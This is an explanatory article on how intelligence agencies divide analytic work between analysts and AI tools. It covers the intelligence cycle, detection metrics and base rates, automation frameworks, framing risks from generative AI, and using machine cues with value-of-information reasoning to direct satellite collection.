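# Human-machine teaming in intelligence analysis, and why analytic AI is often kept out of tactical decisions

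## What intelligence analysts do and which machine outputs reach them

Intelligence analysts turn information about other states, armed groups and events into judgments that a government or a military commander can use. They work in civilian agencies such as the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and in the intelligence cells of military headquarters. Software now does some of the work that used to require a trained person, such as picking out vehicles in satellite images, translating intercepted calls and drafting paragraphs. In human-machine teaming, people and software share a task, each doing part of it and responding to the other's output. *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), from Britain's defence research laboratory, Dstl, describes it more loosely as a way of getting people to work well with technology.

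An analytic system is software whose output informs an analyst's judgment and does not itself trigger an action. That second condition is important because armed forces also use software to help choose targets, where delays of minutes matter and a mistake can kill the wrong people. Much of the debate about AI in intelligence concerns how far tools built for analysis should be used for targeting. Public information about both uses is patchy and comes mostly from the United States, Britain, Germany and Israel. Agencies describe their tools in speeches and press statements more often than they publish tests of them.

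### From a question to a report

Suppose a defence minister asks whether a neighbouring country's army is preparing to attack. The request starts what agencies call the intelligence cycle. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the 18 American intelligence organisations, lists six steps in *How the IC Works*: planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation. British doctrine divides much the same work into four steps, with analysis inside processing, according to the summary in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Counter-intelligence and Security Support to Joint Operations*.

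The minister's question is too broad to hand to a satellite operator, so in the planning step the staff break it into narrower questions, such as whether armoured units have left their barracks, whether fuel is moving towards the border, and whether the general staff has cancelled leave. A collection manager then decides which sensors and sources to assign to each.

Collection is the gathering of information by sensors, intercepts, human sources or public search. ODNI distinguishes six kinds:

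- Imagery intelligence consists of pictures. *The Intelligence Cycle*, an archived CIA page for general readers, gives the example of counting the aircraft at a foreign base from a satellite photograph.
- Geospatial intelligence combines imagery with geographic data, for instance to show which roads near the border could carry tanks.
- Signals intelligence comes from intercepts, whether people or machines sent the signal.
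- Human intelligence comes from people, such as an officer in the neighbour's army who talks to a foreign agency.
- Measurement and signature intelligence uses technical traces that identify a particular object, such as the heat pattern of an engine.
- Open-source intelligence uses public material: newspapers, commercial databases, videos that villagers post of passing convoys.

Processing puts collected material into a form analysts can use. Specialists decode messages, translate broadcasts and rewrite human-source reports in a standard format. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, note that there is often more data than anyone can process in a reasonable time. Dstl estimates that processing everything available would take millions of analysts.

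The next step is all-source analysis, in which analysts combine reports from every kind of collection to reach a judgment. For example, imagery might show two of a neighbouring country's tank brigades near the border, while intercepts mention an exercise and a human source reports that officers expect war. Each report has more than one possible explanation, and the neighbour may be staging some of the activity. Under American doctrine, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) summarises it, intelligence staff should counter deception by confirming earlier analysis with several methods. The result is finished intelligence, a reviewed report that gives a decision-maker a judgment and not only raw information.

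The minister reads it and asks whether anyone has seen field hospitals, and the cycle starts again. In practice, the cycle loops back much sooner. An analyst notices that nobody has looked at the railway yards and asks for new pictures before writing anything. An urgent intercept goes to a commander before anyone has analysed it. The Congressional Research Service explains that in a military operation, every phase runs for as long as the operation does. An early machine error can therefore affect later phases, so a bad translation on Monday may determine where the satellite points on Tuesday.

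### Describing, explaining, forecasting and recommending

"Two tank brigades have moved to within 30 kilometres of the border" is a description. "They moved because the government wants concessions in the trade talks" is an explanation, or more exactly a causal account. From it the minister learns what caused the move and what would have been different without that cause. "An attack in the next month is unlikely" is a forecast. "The minister should mobilise the reserves" is a recommendation.

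These statements fail in different ways. A second satellite pass can check the description. Analysts must weigh the explanation against rival explanations of the same movements, while the people who know the answer are hiding it. They have to wait to test the forecast, and even then a single outcome is a poor test, because unlikely things sometimes happen. The recommendation depends on how much money the minister will spend to be ready, and how much risk of provoking the neighbour the minister will accept, and intelligence cannot settle either question.

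Dstl similarly distinguishes puzzles, which new information can settle, from mysteries, which stem from human behaviour and may have no answer yet. The minister's question contains both. New information could largely settle whether the neighbour's army is able to attack this week, but the neighbour's president may not yet have decided whether to order an attack.

American agencies ask analysts for the first three kinds of statement and generally not for the fourth. The archived CIA page describes the analyst's job as assessing what is happening, why, what might occur next and how it affects American interests. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026), written for the research institute RAND, gives a similar list: judgments, forecasts and insights.

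Analysts avoid advocating policy partly for legal reasons. Congress required ODNI to make someone responsible for keeping finished intelligence objective and "independent of political considerations", a phrase that ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards* quotes from the statute. ODNI's *ICD 203*, the directive that implements this requirement, forbids analysts to shape an assessment to advocate a policy. The rule also has a practical basis, because an analyst who has argued for mobilisation has a stake in the threat being real, and a minister who suspects this will discount the next report. Martin's *AI and expertise* describes intelligence as a service to which decision-makers delegate their senses and their sense-making, and on that view they still make the choice themselves.

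This rule has to be enforced, and enforcement can also be political. The CIA (2026) announced that it was retracting or substantively revising 19 reports from the past decade because it judged that they were not independent of political considerations. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had identified the reports.

Analysis is also less separate from decision-making in a military headquarters than in a civilian agency. Nitzl and colleagues include recommending a course of action among the things that analysis may offer a commander. Under American joint doctrine, intelligence staff analyse the enemy's vulnerabilities, nominate objectives and help make attacks on targets possible. A decision support system is software that gives a commander analyses, options or recommendations but leaves the decision to a person. A program that only counts tanks for an analyst is less directly involved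 in the decision, though the same count can also be used in a decision support system.

### The machine outputs an analyst meets

Most analysts get little training in what an AI tool's output represents, according to *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs (2026)*, a primer for all-source analysts. The table lists the common types of output. Several come from large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions, summarise and draft.

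| Output | How software produces it | In the border case |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A vision model, trained on images in which people have marked the objects, scores each part of a new image and flags scores above a threshold. | The label "tank" on a shape in a railway yard |
| Ranking | A search program scores each report against a query, by shared words or by closeness of meaning, and sorts the reports by score. | Reports on fuel convoys at the top of the queue |
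| Extracted names and places | A model trained on labelled text assigns words to categories such as person, place, organisation and time. | A map of every village in the reports |
| Translation | A model trained on matching texts in two languages generates a likely rendering, piece by piece. | An intercepted call in the analyst's own language |
| Summary | A model cuts the less important words and sentences, or generates a new and shorter text. | Forty pages on an exercise in one paragraph |
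| Proposed hypothesis | A large language model generates explanations from the reports in its prompt and the patterns in its training text. | "The movements may be a routine troop rotation" |
| Forecast | A statistical model fitted to past cases, or a large language model, gives a probability for the new case. | A 12% chance of a border crossing within 30 days |
| Draft | A large language model generates paragraphs from notes, reports and instructions on format. | A first version of the minister's report |

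Nitzl and colleagues describe deepCOM, a German demonstrator that combines several of these in one tool. Military analysts usually have only keyword search, because their databases sit in secure environments. Keyword search ranks texts by how often the search words occur, so the analyst must first break a question into keywords, and an irrelevant text can rank high. deepCOM takes the whole question and returns an answer with references to the full texts. It also handles two spellings of the same Syrian airfield's name.

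Its name-finder is a German retraining of BERT, a language model from Google. A further step converts each word to its base form, so that "Mittelmeers" and "Mittelmeer" count as the same sea. Rare names sometimes end up in the wrong category. The summariser reduces each paragraph to one sentence, mostly by leaving out parts of sentences, which cuts a text to between a third and a half of its length. Under other settings, the summaries included too much outside knowledge from the model's training data. This is a problem for intelligence work because a sentence in such a summary can be true but come from none of the reports in the file. Language models also hallucinate, which means they produce false content that sounds convincing. References to the sources reduce that problem but don't remove it.

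In 1964 the CIA was already worrying about Soviet work on artificial intelligence, according to Mulligan's *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026). That research included pattern recognition, and the Soviets were using machine learning to judge how serious a burn was. Serious use of computer vision began in 2017, when the Pentagon started Project Maven to find objects in drone video. Around 2020 a Washington research institute found analysts still keeping spreadsheets by hand, and CSIS's *The Analytic Edge* listed machine summaries, alerts to unusual activity and machine-made alternative hypotheses as things analysts could have in future. Language models then made much of that list possible. The CIA's Open Source Enterprise launched an internal tool similar to ChatGPT, the Belfer Center (2024) reported, and by 2024 Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, was also using AI, according to Semafor's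 *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and had produced its first AI-generated intelligence report. He also announced AI "coworkers" that will help to draft key judgments, check drafts against the agency's standards and flag trends, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Two months later a presidential memorandum ordered American intelligence agencies to buy AI faster, ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026) reported.

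### Measuring how often a machine is right

Suppose a detector searches 1,000 satellite images for rocket launchers, and 10 of the images contain one. The base rate, the share of examined cases in which the thing sought is present, is 1%. The detector flags 8 of the 10 images that contain a launcher and 99 of the 990 that don't.

- Recall is the share of real cases that a system finds: 8 out of 10, or 80%.
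- The false alarm rate is the share of empty cases that it flags anyway: 99 out of 990, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of its alerts that are correct: 8 out of 107, or about 7.5%.

An analyst who opens an alert from this detector will find a launcher roughly one time in thirteen. That sounds like a poor detector, but the scarcity of launchers accounts for much of it. Run the same software on 1,000 images of which 500 contain a launcher, and it gives 400 correct alerts and 50 false ones, a precision of 89%. The general relation is:

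precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

So a precision figure from a test set full of launchers is a poor guide to precision on a border where launchers are rare. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is an even worse guide, because software that never flagged anything would score 99% on the first set of images.

Operators can also change the detector's threshold. Lowering it finds more launchers but raises more false alarms. Whether a missed launcher is worse than a false alarm depends on what happens after an alert. If an analyst checks every alert before anyone acts, a false alarm wastes a minute or so, while a missed launcher may leave the minister without a warning.

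Ish, Ettinger and Ferris (2021), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis*, advise agencies to learn the measures that system designers use and to keep testing a system after it goes into use, because conditions change. If a neighbouring country starts parking its launchers under nets, for example, last year's recall figure no longer holds. These measures suit detections and extracted names, where someone can count hits and misses, but they suit proposed hypotheses and drafts much less well.

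### How much time there is, and whether an error can be undone

Armies usually sort decisions by scope. A tactical decision concerns a particular engagement. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-0* (2022) defines an operation as a sequence of tactical actions with a common purpose. Strategy concerns the aims of the war or of the state. When deciding how far to rely on software, it is more useful to consider how much time is available and whether anyone can undo an error.

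A strategic decision, such as whether to mobilise or seek an alliance, usually allows weeks or longer, so people can question the analysis and often change course before the worst consequences arrive. An operational decision, such as where to place a division, allows days or weeks, and a commander can partly correct a mistake but loses lives and ground in doing so. A tactical decision, such as whether to fire at a vehicle on the screen, allows seconds to hours, and nobody can take back a missile once it has hit. Some decisions don't fit this pattern. Starting a war is a strategic decision that no one can undo, and sending a drone for a second look is a tactical decision that risks very little.

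Targeting, the selection of targets and of the means to act on them, takes place at all three levels, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*. In deliberate targeting, staff select and review targets well before an attack. Dynamic targeting covers targets found or changed too late for that planning, with a decision in minutes or hours. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the American joint doctrine, distinguishes the two mainly by timing.

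In deliberate targeting, the staff vet and validate a target and put it on a list. They then schedule the attack or keep it "on call" until the target appears. Dynamic targeting usually takes place within the current 24-hour period and deals with unexpected targets and known targets that were not included in the plan. The same general standards of care apply to both, but in dynamic targeting the staff may know less about the target when they strike. The doctrine requires them to have enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements. The categories overlap, since the staff plan an attack on an on-call target through deliberate targeting but normally carry it out through dynamic targeting.

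The U.S. Air Force warns against equating deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones. For example, planners may schedule the destruction of a bridge, a fixed target, for a certain hour to trap an enemy column. If the column arrives early, the ground commander may want that plan changed at once. Mobile missile launchers are the usual hard case. The staff know that the launchers exist and can prepare for them weeks ahead, but they do not know where they are. When one appears on a road, the staff have at most its "dwell time" for checking, which is the doctrinal term for how long they expect it to stay there.

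## Deciding which steps the machine does and which the analyst keeps

Staff may have only minutes to check a launcher sighted on a road, but analysts have days or weeks to answer the minister's question about the neighbouring army. That is long enough to decide which steps software should do and which an analyst should keep. Engineers faced the same problem in cockpits and control rooms decades before intelligence agencies had language models, and agencies can borrow from their work.

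### Four stages, each automated to its own degree

Early schemes treated automation as a single scale, such as the ten levels that the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978. At the lowest level, a person does everything. Around the middle, the computer suggests one option and carries it out if the person approves. At the highest level, the computer decides and acts without consulting anyone.

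*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, which a single scale can't represent well. In the border case, software could collect satellite images on its own and give an analyst a provisional count of tanks, while the minister decided on mobilisation without any machine advice.

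The four stages also help distinguish kinds of system. An analytic system automates only the first two stages. A decision support system also automates part of the third when it lists or ranks options. A weapon that picks a target and fires without approval automates all four.

Parasuraman and colleagues choose how far to automate a stage mainly by the effect on the person: mental workload, situational awareness, complacency and loss of skill. The machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action come second. This order makes sense because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. An analyst who no longer translates calls, for example, has to judge translations instead, and may find it harder to stay alert.

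Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with their colleague David Kaber that models like this scheme may not describe what operators of complex systems actually do. They want research to move from artificial laboratory tasks to real operating environments. The scheme is therefore useful for describing a design, but a poor basis for predicting how analysts will behave when they use it. It is also too coarse for intelligence work, because its category of "analysing information" covers both translating a phone call and explaining a president's motives.

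### Sorting tools by what happens to their output

Ish and colleagues offer a finer division, designed for intelligence work. They sort the functions of AI systems by who or what uses the output next, because that determines the consequences of an error.

- *Collection support* directs the next collection, as when software uses intercepts to tell a satellite where to look. A wrong cue wastes sensor time.
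- *Information prioritisation* chooses which reports an analyst sees first. A bad choice wastes reading time, and a useful report that the software ranks low may go unread.
- *Automated analysis* changes the material without human supervision, for instance by transcribing, translating and summarising a call. An error here gives people a false picture of the world, and they may act on it.
- *Evaluation support* grades the agency's own work, for instance by scoring finished reports for objectivity. An error can end a good programme or hold back a good analyst.

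One product can perform several of these functions. For example, an assistant might show an analyst how often governments in similar trouble have fallen, point to a new report, and show that the analyst's own accuracy has dropped. Each of these three functions needs its own test.

Ish and colleagues could reason fairly directly about the value of the first two functions because both use a countable resource, either sensor time or analyst time. The consequences of an error in automated analysis or evaluation support usually depend on what decision-makers go on to do, which is very hard to trace.

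They built a mathematical model for prioritisation, which a small invented example illustrates. Suppose 10,000 reports arrive overnight and 100 of them are relevant to the minister's question. The analyst can choose between two filters, and reads the reports that the chosen filter marks in no particular order, then reads others at random if there is time.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports marked | 200 | 500 |
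| Useful reports among them | 60 | 85 |
| Accuracy over all 10,000 | 98.2% | 95.7% |
| Useful reports found if the analyst reads 200 | 60 | 34 |
| Useful reports found if the analyst reads 500 | about 61 | 85 |

Filter A is more accurate, but an analyst with time to read 500 reports does much better with filter B. A is better if the analyst has time for only 200, so the choice depends on staffing as well as software. In the model, the best setting under most conditions has the filter mark exactly as many reports as the analyst can read, so an agency that loses half its analysts should reset the filter.

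Agencies sometimes use a simpler rule and hand over a task once software does it as well as people do. Ish and colleagues think this rule works in fewer cases than it seems to. Software and people can have the same error rate but make different errors. For example, people might miss vehicles in badly lit images, while the software misses them in crowded ones. If the neighbour moves its launchers at night, people would then probably miss more of them than the software would, despite the equal error rates.

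The same error rate also does more harm when the machine handles more cases than people did. Suppose human reviewers check 200 sound reports a year and wrongly mark 5% of them as biased, so about 10 authors get an unfair mark. Software with the same error rate that reviews all 10,000 sound reports would produce about 500, and the office that hears appeals would need many more staff. The rule can also be too strict. A detector that gives more false alarms than a person but misses fewer launchers fails the rule because it matches the person on only one of the two measures, yet it may be the better choice.

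### Tests for handing over a step

Before handing a step to a machine, an agency should know whether anyone will see the errors. If a detector labels a shed as a tank, the analyst can look at the shed and see the mistake, but nobody will notice that a filter has ranked a vital report 9,000th, because nobody reads that far down the list.

Whoever divides the work should also know the consequences of each kind of error. Ish and colleagues expect that strategic analysts can tolerate more false alarms than tactical analysts, because they have more time to corroborate the software's output.

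Steps also differ in how long the machine's output takes to check. An analyst can recount the tanks in one image in a minute or two. But checking that a one-paragraph summary of forty pages leaves out nothing important means reading all forty pages, so the summary saves no time.

Finally, software fitted to past cases works best on new cases that resemble them. In *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study for the U.S. Air Force, Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025) conclude that analysts can anticipate many failures if they know the limits of a system's training data. An analyst who knows that the detector learned from summer images can be more careful when using it on images with snow.

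The table applies these tests to five steps in answering the minister.

| Step | Can the analyst see an error? | Which error costs more? | Is checking quicker than doing the work? | Does the past resemble the present? | Sensible division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the vehicles in an image of a railway yard | Yes, with the image open | A missed vehicle, if it is one of many | Yes | Yes, until the army changes its vehicles or camouflage | The machine counts and the analyst checks |
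| Sort 10,000 reports | Only among the reports ranked high | A useful report ranked low | No, except by sampling | Mostly, until new names and topics appear | The machine sorts and the analyst reads a sample from the bottom |
| Translate an intercepted call | Only with knowledge of the language | A wrong word that reverses the meaning | Yes for a linguist, no for anyone else | Mostly, though slang and code words change | The machine translates and a linguist checks the calls that matter most |
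| List possible explanations of the troop movements | A weak explanation, yes; a missing one, no | A missing explanation | Yes for each explanation listed | Partly | Both make a list, the analyst first |
| Judge which explanation is right | Often not until much later | Either may be disastrous | No | Often not | The analyst judges and the machine looks for objections |

These answers can change if, for example, an agency has no linguist for the neighbour's language. It then cannot check translations, and should trust a judgment less if it rests on one machine-translated call. The fifth step is the hardest to hand over, for reasons that have little to do with the model's ability. No test can quickly reject a wrong explanation of why a general moved two brigades. AI has advanced especially quickly in programming and mathematics, where a test or a proof checker can reject a wrong answer within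 minutes.

### The division that agencies describe

The CIA says its planned AI "coworkers" will split the work with analysts in roughly the same way. Deputy director Michael Ellis promised that the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts", according to *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. It will help with triage and leave further review to people. Ellis expects the coworkers to be part of every CIA analytic platform within two years, according to Semafor.

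One of their tasks, helping to draft key judgments (the main conclusions of a report), fits that promise badly. A machine that does this proposes an answer, so whether the analyst still does the thinking depends largely on whether they formed a view before reading the draft. Ellis does not say whether they would.

Ellis said that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, models that carry out a series of steps on their own and choose each step based on the last. *Spies Adopt AI but Doubts Arise About Its Reliability* reports that Israel Soong, deputy director of the CIA's Office of AI, described a morning when agents would already have sorted the overnight intelligence, highlighted the most relevant development and collated the reporting for an officer to review.

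Current models can do much of this. But the arrangement combines prioritisation with automated analysis, so the officer sees only what the agents selected, in the agents' words. Errors also accumulate along a chain of steps. If five steps are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors that nobody catches, all five are right only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). An officer who reviews only the final page has fewer chances to catch a mistake than one who sees the material at each step.

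Some of this is already in use where data is plentiful. The CIA's OSIRIS platform uses language models to summarise large amounts of open-source material and lets analysts ask questions about it through a chatbot, according to *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* in The Cipher Brief, an American national security news site. However, faster processing may only shift the backlog to a later step. Ish and colleagues cite a warning from the intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal that after tools such as Project Maven's have processed the data, people must still sift and analyse it, using skills gained through training and experience.

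Agencies also need to be able to work without the machine. Earlier in 2026, the White House ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's AI tools after the company refused to ease its restrictions on Pentagon use of them for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. Anthropic brought a legal challenge against the order. Ellis said that the CIA could not let "the whims of a single company" constrain it and would use several suppliers. Having another supplier helps if one model becomes unavailable, but it helps less if analysts have forgotten how to do the work themselves.

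Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in September 2026, gives a reason these choices also concern the minister. Policymakers delegate to intelligence services because they cannot sit in on another government's deliberations or inspect an enemy's missiles themselves. An analyst who gives part of that work to software therefore seems to be delegating it a second time. The minister can ask the analyst for the reasons for a report's conclusion, and the analyst needs a better answer than that the software produced it.

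Warren and colleagues recommend a more gradual route for the U.S. Air Force. They study sense-making, which means turning scattered information into an understanding of a situation, and concentrate on combining several kinds of intelligence to find and track targets. They advise starting with AI that fits into existing workflows, partly because staff are tired of new tools and partly to prepare for more disruptive systems later. They also see a continuing use for expert systems, an older form of AI that applies rules written by people. These systems handle unfamiliar cases badly, but an analyst can read the rule that produced a wrong answer. To limit the loss of skill, Warren and colleagues suggest building datasets that analysts can use to practise recognising useful information themselves.

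### When the machine influences the question

The divisions described so far assume that the steps stay separate. The most serious objection is that generative AI influences how an analyst understands a problem, even when the analyst asks it for only a little help.

For example, an analyst asks for a summary of forty reports on a neighbouring country's troop movements, and the model calls the movements "the annual exercise" in its first sentence. The analyst then asks whether this year's exercise is larger than last year's, and the model answers well. By the third request, the analyst is focused on the size of the exercise and hasn't asked whether the movements are an exercise at all. The analyst still makes the final judgment, but considers fewer possibilities.

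Human colleagues influence each other in the same way, but a model can influence every analyst in the agency at once, at every stage of their work. If many analysts use one model, they may drift towards the same mainstream interpretation. The model's confident prose can make a guess seem well founded, especially to someone with a deadline. Junior analysts may also spend less time arguing with a mentor, which is how many of them learn to frame a problem.

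The theory behind the objection comes from the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who argued that thinking is spread across people, tools and surroundings. His theory makes the objection plausible but doesn't show how large the effect is among intelligence analysts. An agency could measure the effect by giving two groups of analysts the same reports, showing one group a model's summary first, and comparing the questions and explanations each group writes down.

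The concern about framing does not depend on the claim, which people who raise it sometimes add, that language models only rearrange patterns and cannot reason or produce new knowledge. That claim is outdated, since current models solve research problems that people had failed to solve. The concern may grow as models improve, because a good summary is easier to accept without question than a clumsy one.

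Dividing the work can still help despite this objection, but the order of the steps matters. An analyst can break the minister's question into parts and write down some explanations before opening the model's version, which is why the table has the analyst make a list first. Agencies can also use several different models, assign someone to argue the opposite case, and log what the machine contributed. These precautions take time, so they reduce the saving that led the agency to buy the software.

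### Proposals to replace the intelligence cycle

Other writers think fitting AI into the existing steps is a mistake because those steps are out of date. Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025), in *Emergent Intelligence*, propose replacing the intelligence cycle with a network of human-AI teams in which collection, analysis and delivery happen at the same time. These teams would make decisions within their own missions without asking for approval each time. Grunspan is a former CIA director of digital futures, and the other two work on AI and digital strategy at the agency.

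One proposal divides the work differently in each of three phases. AI would first automate routine work while officers check its output. It would then work with officers, combining many sources while they guide the hypotheses. In the last phase, AI would find and exploit opportunities to influence an adversary's behaviour, while people concentrate on oversight, ethics and final decisions.

Grunspan and colleagues acknowledge that the plan relies heavily on substantial advances in AI. Much of the first phase is already possible, and current agents can do a good deal of the second. However, an all-source analyst would worry that the AI synthesises new data to fill gaps in the second phase. If nobody has photographed the railway yards, that gap is worth knowing about, and an analyst could mistake a plausible estimate for evidence.

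The last phase raises a different problem, which better models would not solve. It moves from analysing information to choosing and carrying out actions, in the terms of Parasuraman and colleagues. Russo (2026), in *Emergent Intelligence or Emergent Advocacy?*, objects that this blurs the line between analysis and advocacy of a policy or an operation. A team that has designed a campaign to change the neighbour's behaviour has an interest in finding that the campaign is working. The American rule against policy advocacy exists to prevent this conflict of interest.

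*Software-Defined Intelligence*, another article from September 2026, argues for a similarly broad change. Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, describes six components of "software-defined intelligence", proposes investments and policy changes to bring them about, and warns that without change American agencies could become obsolete before they notice. The warning has some basis, since intelligence agencies now supply a rapidly shrinking share of the information that reaches decision-makers, according to The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*. That article recommends a milder change, keeping the core principles of analysis and modernising how analysts apply them. Competition from other suppliers is a reason for agencies to work faster, but not a basis for deciding which judgments to give to a machine.

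The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, written by people who are building an intelligence team around AI, proposes abandoning the cycle but still limits AI mostly to preparation and presentation. In its model, software collects, tags and sorts large volumes of material, and later adapts the results to each customer. Analysts decide which sources to believe and how much weight to give each. The software records those decisions as analysts make them, so a customer can examine the reasoning at any time without waiting for a finished report.

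They accept that models can reason, often fluently. They would still keep judgment human because a model's account of its reasoning is not a reliable record of why it reached its conclusion, so nobody can properly audit that reasoning. This argument is more durable than a claim that models cannot reason.

People's accounts of their own reasoning are also unreliable, and the same article complains that analysts have often formed judgments by reflex and recorded them poorly. The argument therefore supports having a named person answer for each judgment more strongly than it supports the claim that the person judges better. The article acknowledges that there is not yet a long track record. The system it describes would at least help to produce one, because it stores each judgment unchanged and scores it when the outcome is known. An agency could store a model's judgments in the same way and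 compare them with the analysts'. That would work for a forecast of whether the neighbour attacks within a month, but much less well for an explanation of why the neighbour moved its tanks, since the true reason may never become known.

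## Using machine detections to direct collection

A satellite with a sharp camera can photograph only a few of the places that might matter on a given day. A coarser source that covers all of them is often the cheapest way to choose which ones to photograph. Ish and colleagues class software that helps make this choice as collection support. It produces a cue, which is a signal from a machine or a person that directs a second sensor or an analyst to a particular place.

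NASA automated this process about two decades ago. Its Aqua and Terra satellites searched wide areas for fires with a low-resolution sensor called MODIS, according to SERC (2010), an American teaching site. When the software detected an event that needed more data, it instructed a third satellite, Earth Observing-1, to take a high-resolution image of the spot without human approval. Intelligence staff usually have a person approve such requests, because several urgent questions need the same camera.

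### From an alert to the next look

Suppose the minister's staff want to find the neighbouring army's mobile rocket launchers. A typical search runs like this:

1. A radar satellite covers every site where a launcher could stand, and software scores each site.
2. The software turns each score above a threshold into an alert with a place, a time and a score.
3. A collection manager compares the alert with other requests and picks a sensor that can reach the site soon enough.
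4. An analyst examines the new image and records "launcher", "no launcher" or "cannot tell".
5. The staff update their estimate for that site, engineers add the labelled image to the detector's training and test data, and the collection manager adjusts the threshold or the schedule.

The last step is easy to get wrong. If a radar alert comes at 6 a.m. and the camera passes at 2 p.m., an empty clearing may mean that the alert was false or that the launcher drove away at noon. If the launcher had left but the analyst records a false alarm, the engineers will train the detector to ignore a real launcher. The record should therefore include the time between the alert and the camera pass. Some of that delay can have nothing to do with satellites. The Cipher Brief points out that an analyst may receive a machine-made correlation in seconds and then wait hours or days for other agencies, source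 checks or approval.

Past detections can also be used to list places that regularly produce irrelevant ones. NASA analyses its past fire detections to find places that are always hot, such as industrial plants, and tags new detections there as probably not vegetation fires. Tagging is safer than deleting because a refinery that is hot every day may also be shelled, and an analyst can still open a tagged detection.

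### What a second check gains and loses

Suppose 20 of 10,000 sites hold a launcher. The first sensor has a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%, so it flags 18 launchers and about 100 empty sites, a precision of about 15%. The staff send a second sensor to only those 118 sites. It has a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and we assume for now that its errors are independent of the first sensor's.

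| Group of sites | Launchers | Empty sites | Share with a launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | 20 | 9,980 | 0.2% |
| Flagged by the first sensor | 18 | about 100 | about 15% |
| Flagged, then confirmed | about 14 | about 5 | about 74% |
| Flagged, then rejected | about 4 | about 95 | about 4% |
| Never flagged | 2 | about 9,880 | about 0.02% |

Precision has risen from 15% to 74%, with 118 looks instead of 10,000. But the first sensor missed two of the 20 launchers and the second missed nearly four more, for a total of almost six. Adding another check that every alert must pass removes false alarms, but it can never recover a launcher that an earlier step missed.

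The rejected alerts deserve more attention than they usually get, because about one in 27 is a launcher, compared with about one in 5,000 of the sites the first sensor never flagged. If the camera has time left over, it is much better used on those 98 sites than on a new area.

Odds make it easier to add more checks. Each positive result multiplies the odds by that sensor's recall divided by its false alarm rate:

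odds after both = odds before × (0.90 ÷ 0.01) × (0.80 ÷ 0.05)

The odds start at 20 to 9,980, or 1 to 499. The first alert multiplies them by 90 and the second by 16, which gives odds of about 2.9 to 1, or a probability of about 74%.

This multiplication is valid only if the two sensors' errors are independent. Suppose that 40 of the 100 false alerts are long timber lorries, and that the second sensor also mistakes a timber lorry for a launcher 80% of the time. It then confirms 32 lorries, plus about three of the other 60 false alerts. The staff have 14 launchers among 49 confirmed sites, a precision of about 29%, whereas multiplying the sensors' published rates would still give 74%.

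If both sensors fail on launchers under nets, the second one loses fewer of the launchers that the first one found, because those are mostly in the open. Suppose the second sensor would miss four of the 20 launchers, including the two that the first one missed. The staff then end up with 16 launchers instead of 14. But even if they sent the second sensor to all 10,000 sites, they would still not find the two under nets.

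A second sensor with a worse error rate can be the better choice if it works on a different physical principle. In *On the Detectability of Conflict*, Ren, Calef and colleagues (2020) studied the burning of Rohingya villages in Myanmar. They found unusual patterns in satellite fire detections and showed that radar can detect the razing and burning of buildings through cloud. Cloud does spoil ordinary photographs, so the two checks don't fail on the same days.

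### Choosing the look that could change the judgment

Starting at the top of a ranked list of alerts is often a mistake, partly because scores are less comparable than they look. Each MODIS fire detection has a confidence value from 0% to 100%, and NASA (2026) warns that the value probably means different things in different parts of the world.

Even a perfectly calibrated score gives only the chance that the detected object is there. The staff also need to know what they would do differently if it were. Suppose they estimate a 10% chance of an attack in the next month, and the minister will put the reserves on notice if that estimate reaches 20%. They have the capacity for only one look today.

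The first candidate is a garrison with a score of 95%. The neighbour keeps a launcher there in peace and in war, so the estimate stays at 10% whether or not the launcher is found.

The other candidate is a forest clearing near the border, with a score of 30%. The analysts think there is an 84% chance that an army preparing to attack would put a launcher there, and a 24% chance that an army on exercise would. Finding a launcher in the clearing would raise the chance of an attack to 28%, while finding none would lower it to about 2%. The camera should therefore go to the clearing, although its score is less than a third of the garrison's.

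The value of another look also depends on the quality of the sensor. With the second sensor from the earlier example, a positive result raises the chance of an attack to about 25% and a negative one lowers it to about 4%, so the look can still change the minister's decision. With a poor sensor that has 50% recall and 25% false alarms, the chance would be 14% after a positive result and 8% after a negative one. The look would have no value for this decision because the minister would leave the reserves alone in either case.

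Decision theorists call the quantity at work here the value of information:

value of a look = expected result of deciding after it − expected result of deciding now − its cost

The method's weak point is its inputs. Nobody has a table showing how often armies put launchers in clearings, so 84% and 24% are an analyst's guesses. The method still helps because the analyst has to write the guesses down and a colleague can dispute them. It can mislead if the staff apply it to one look at a time, because three looks that are each too weak to change the decision may be enough to change it together.

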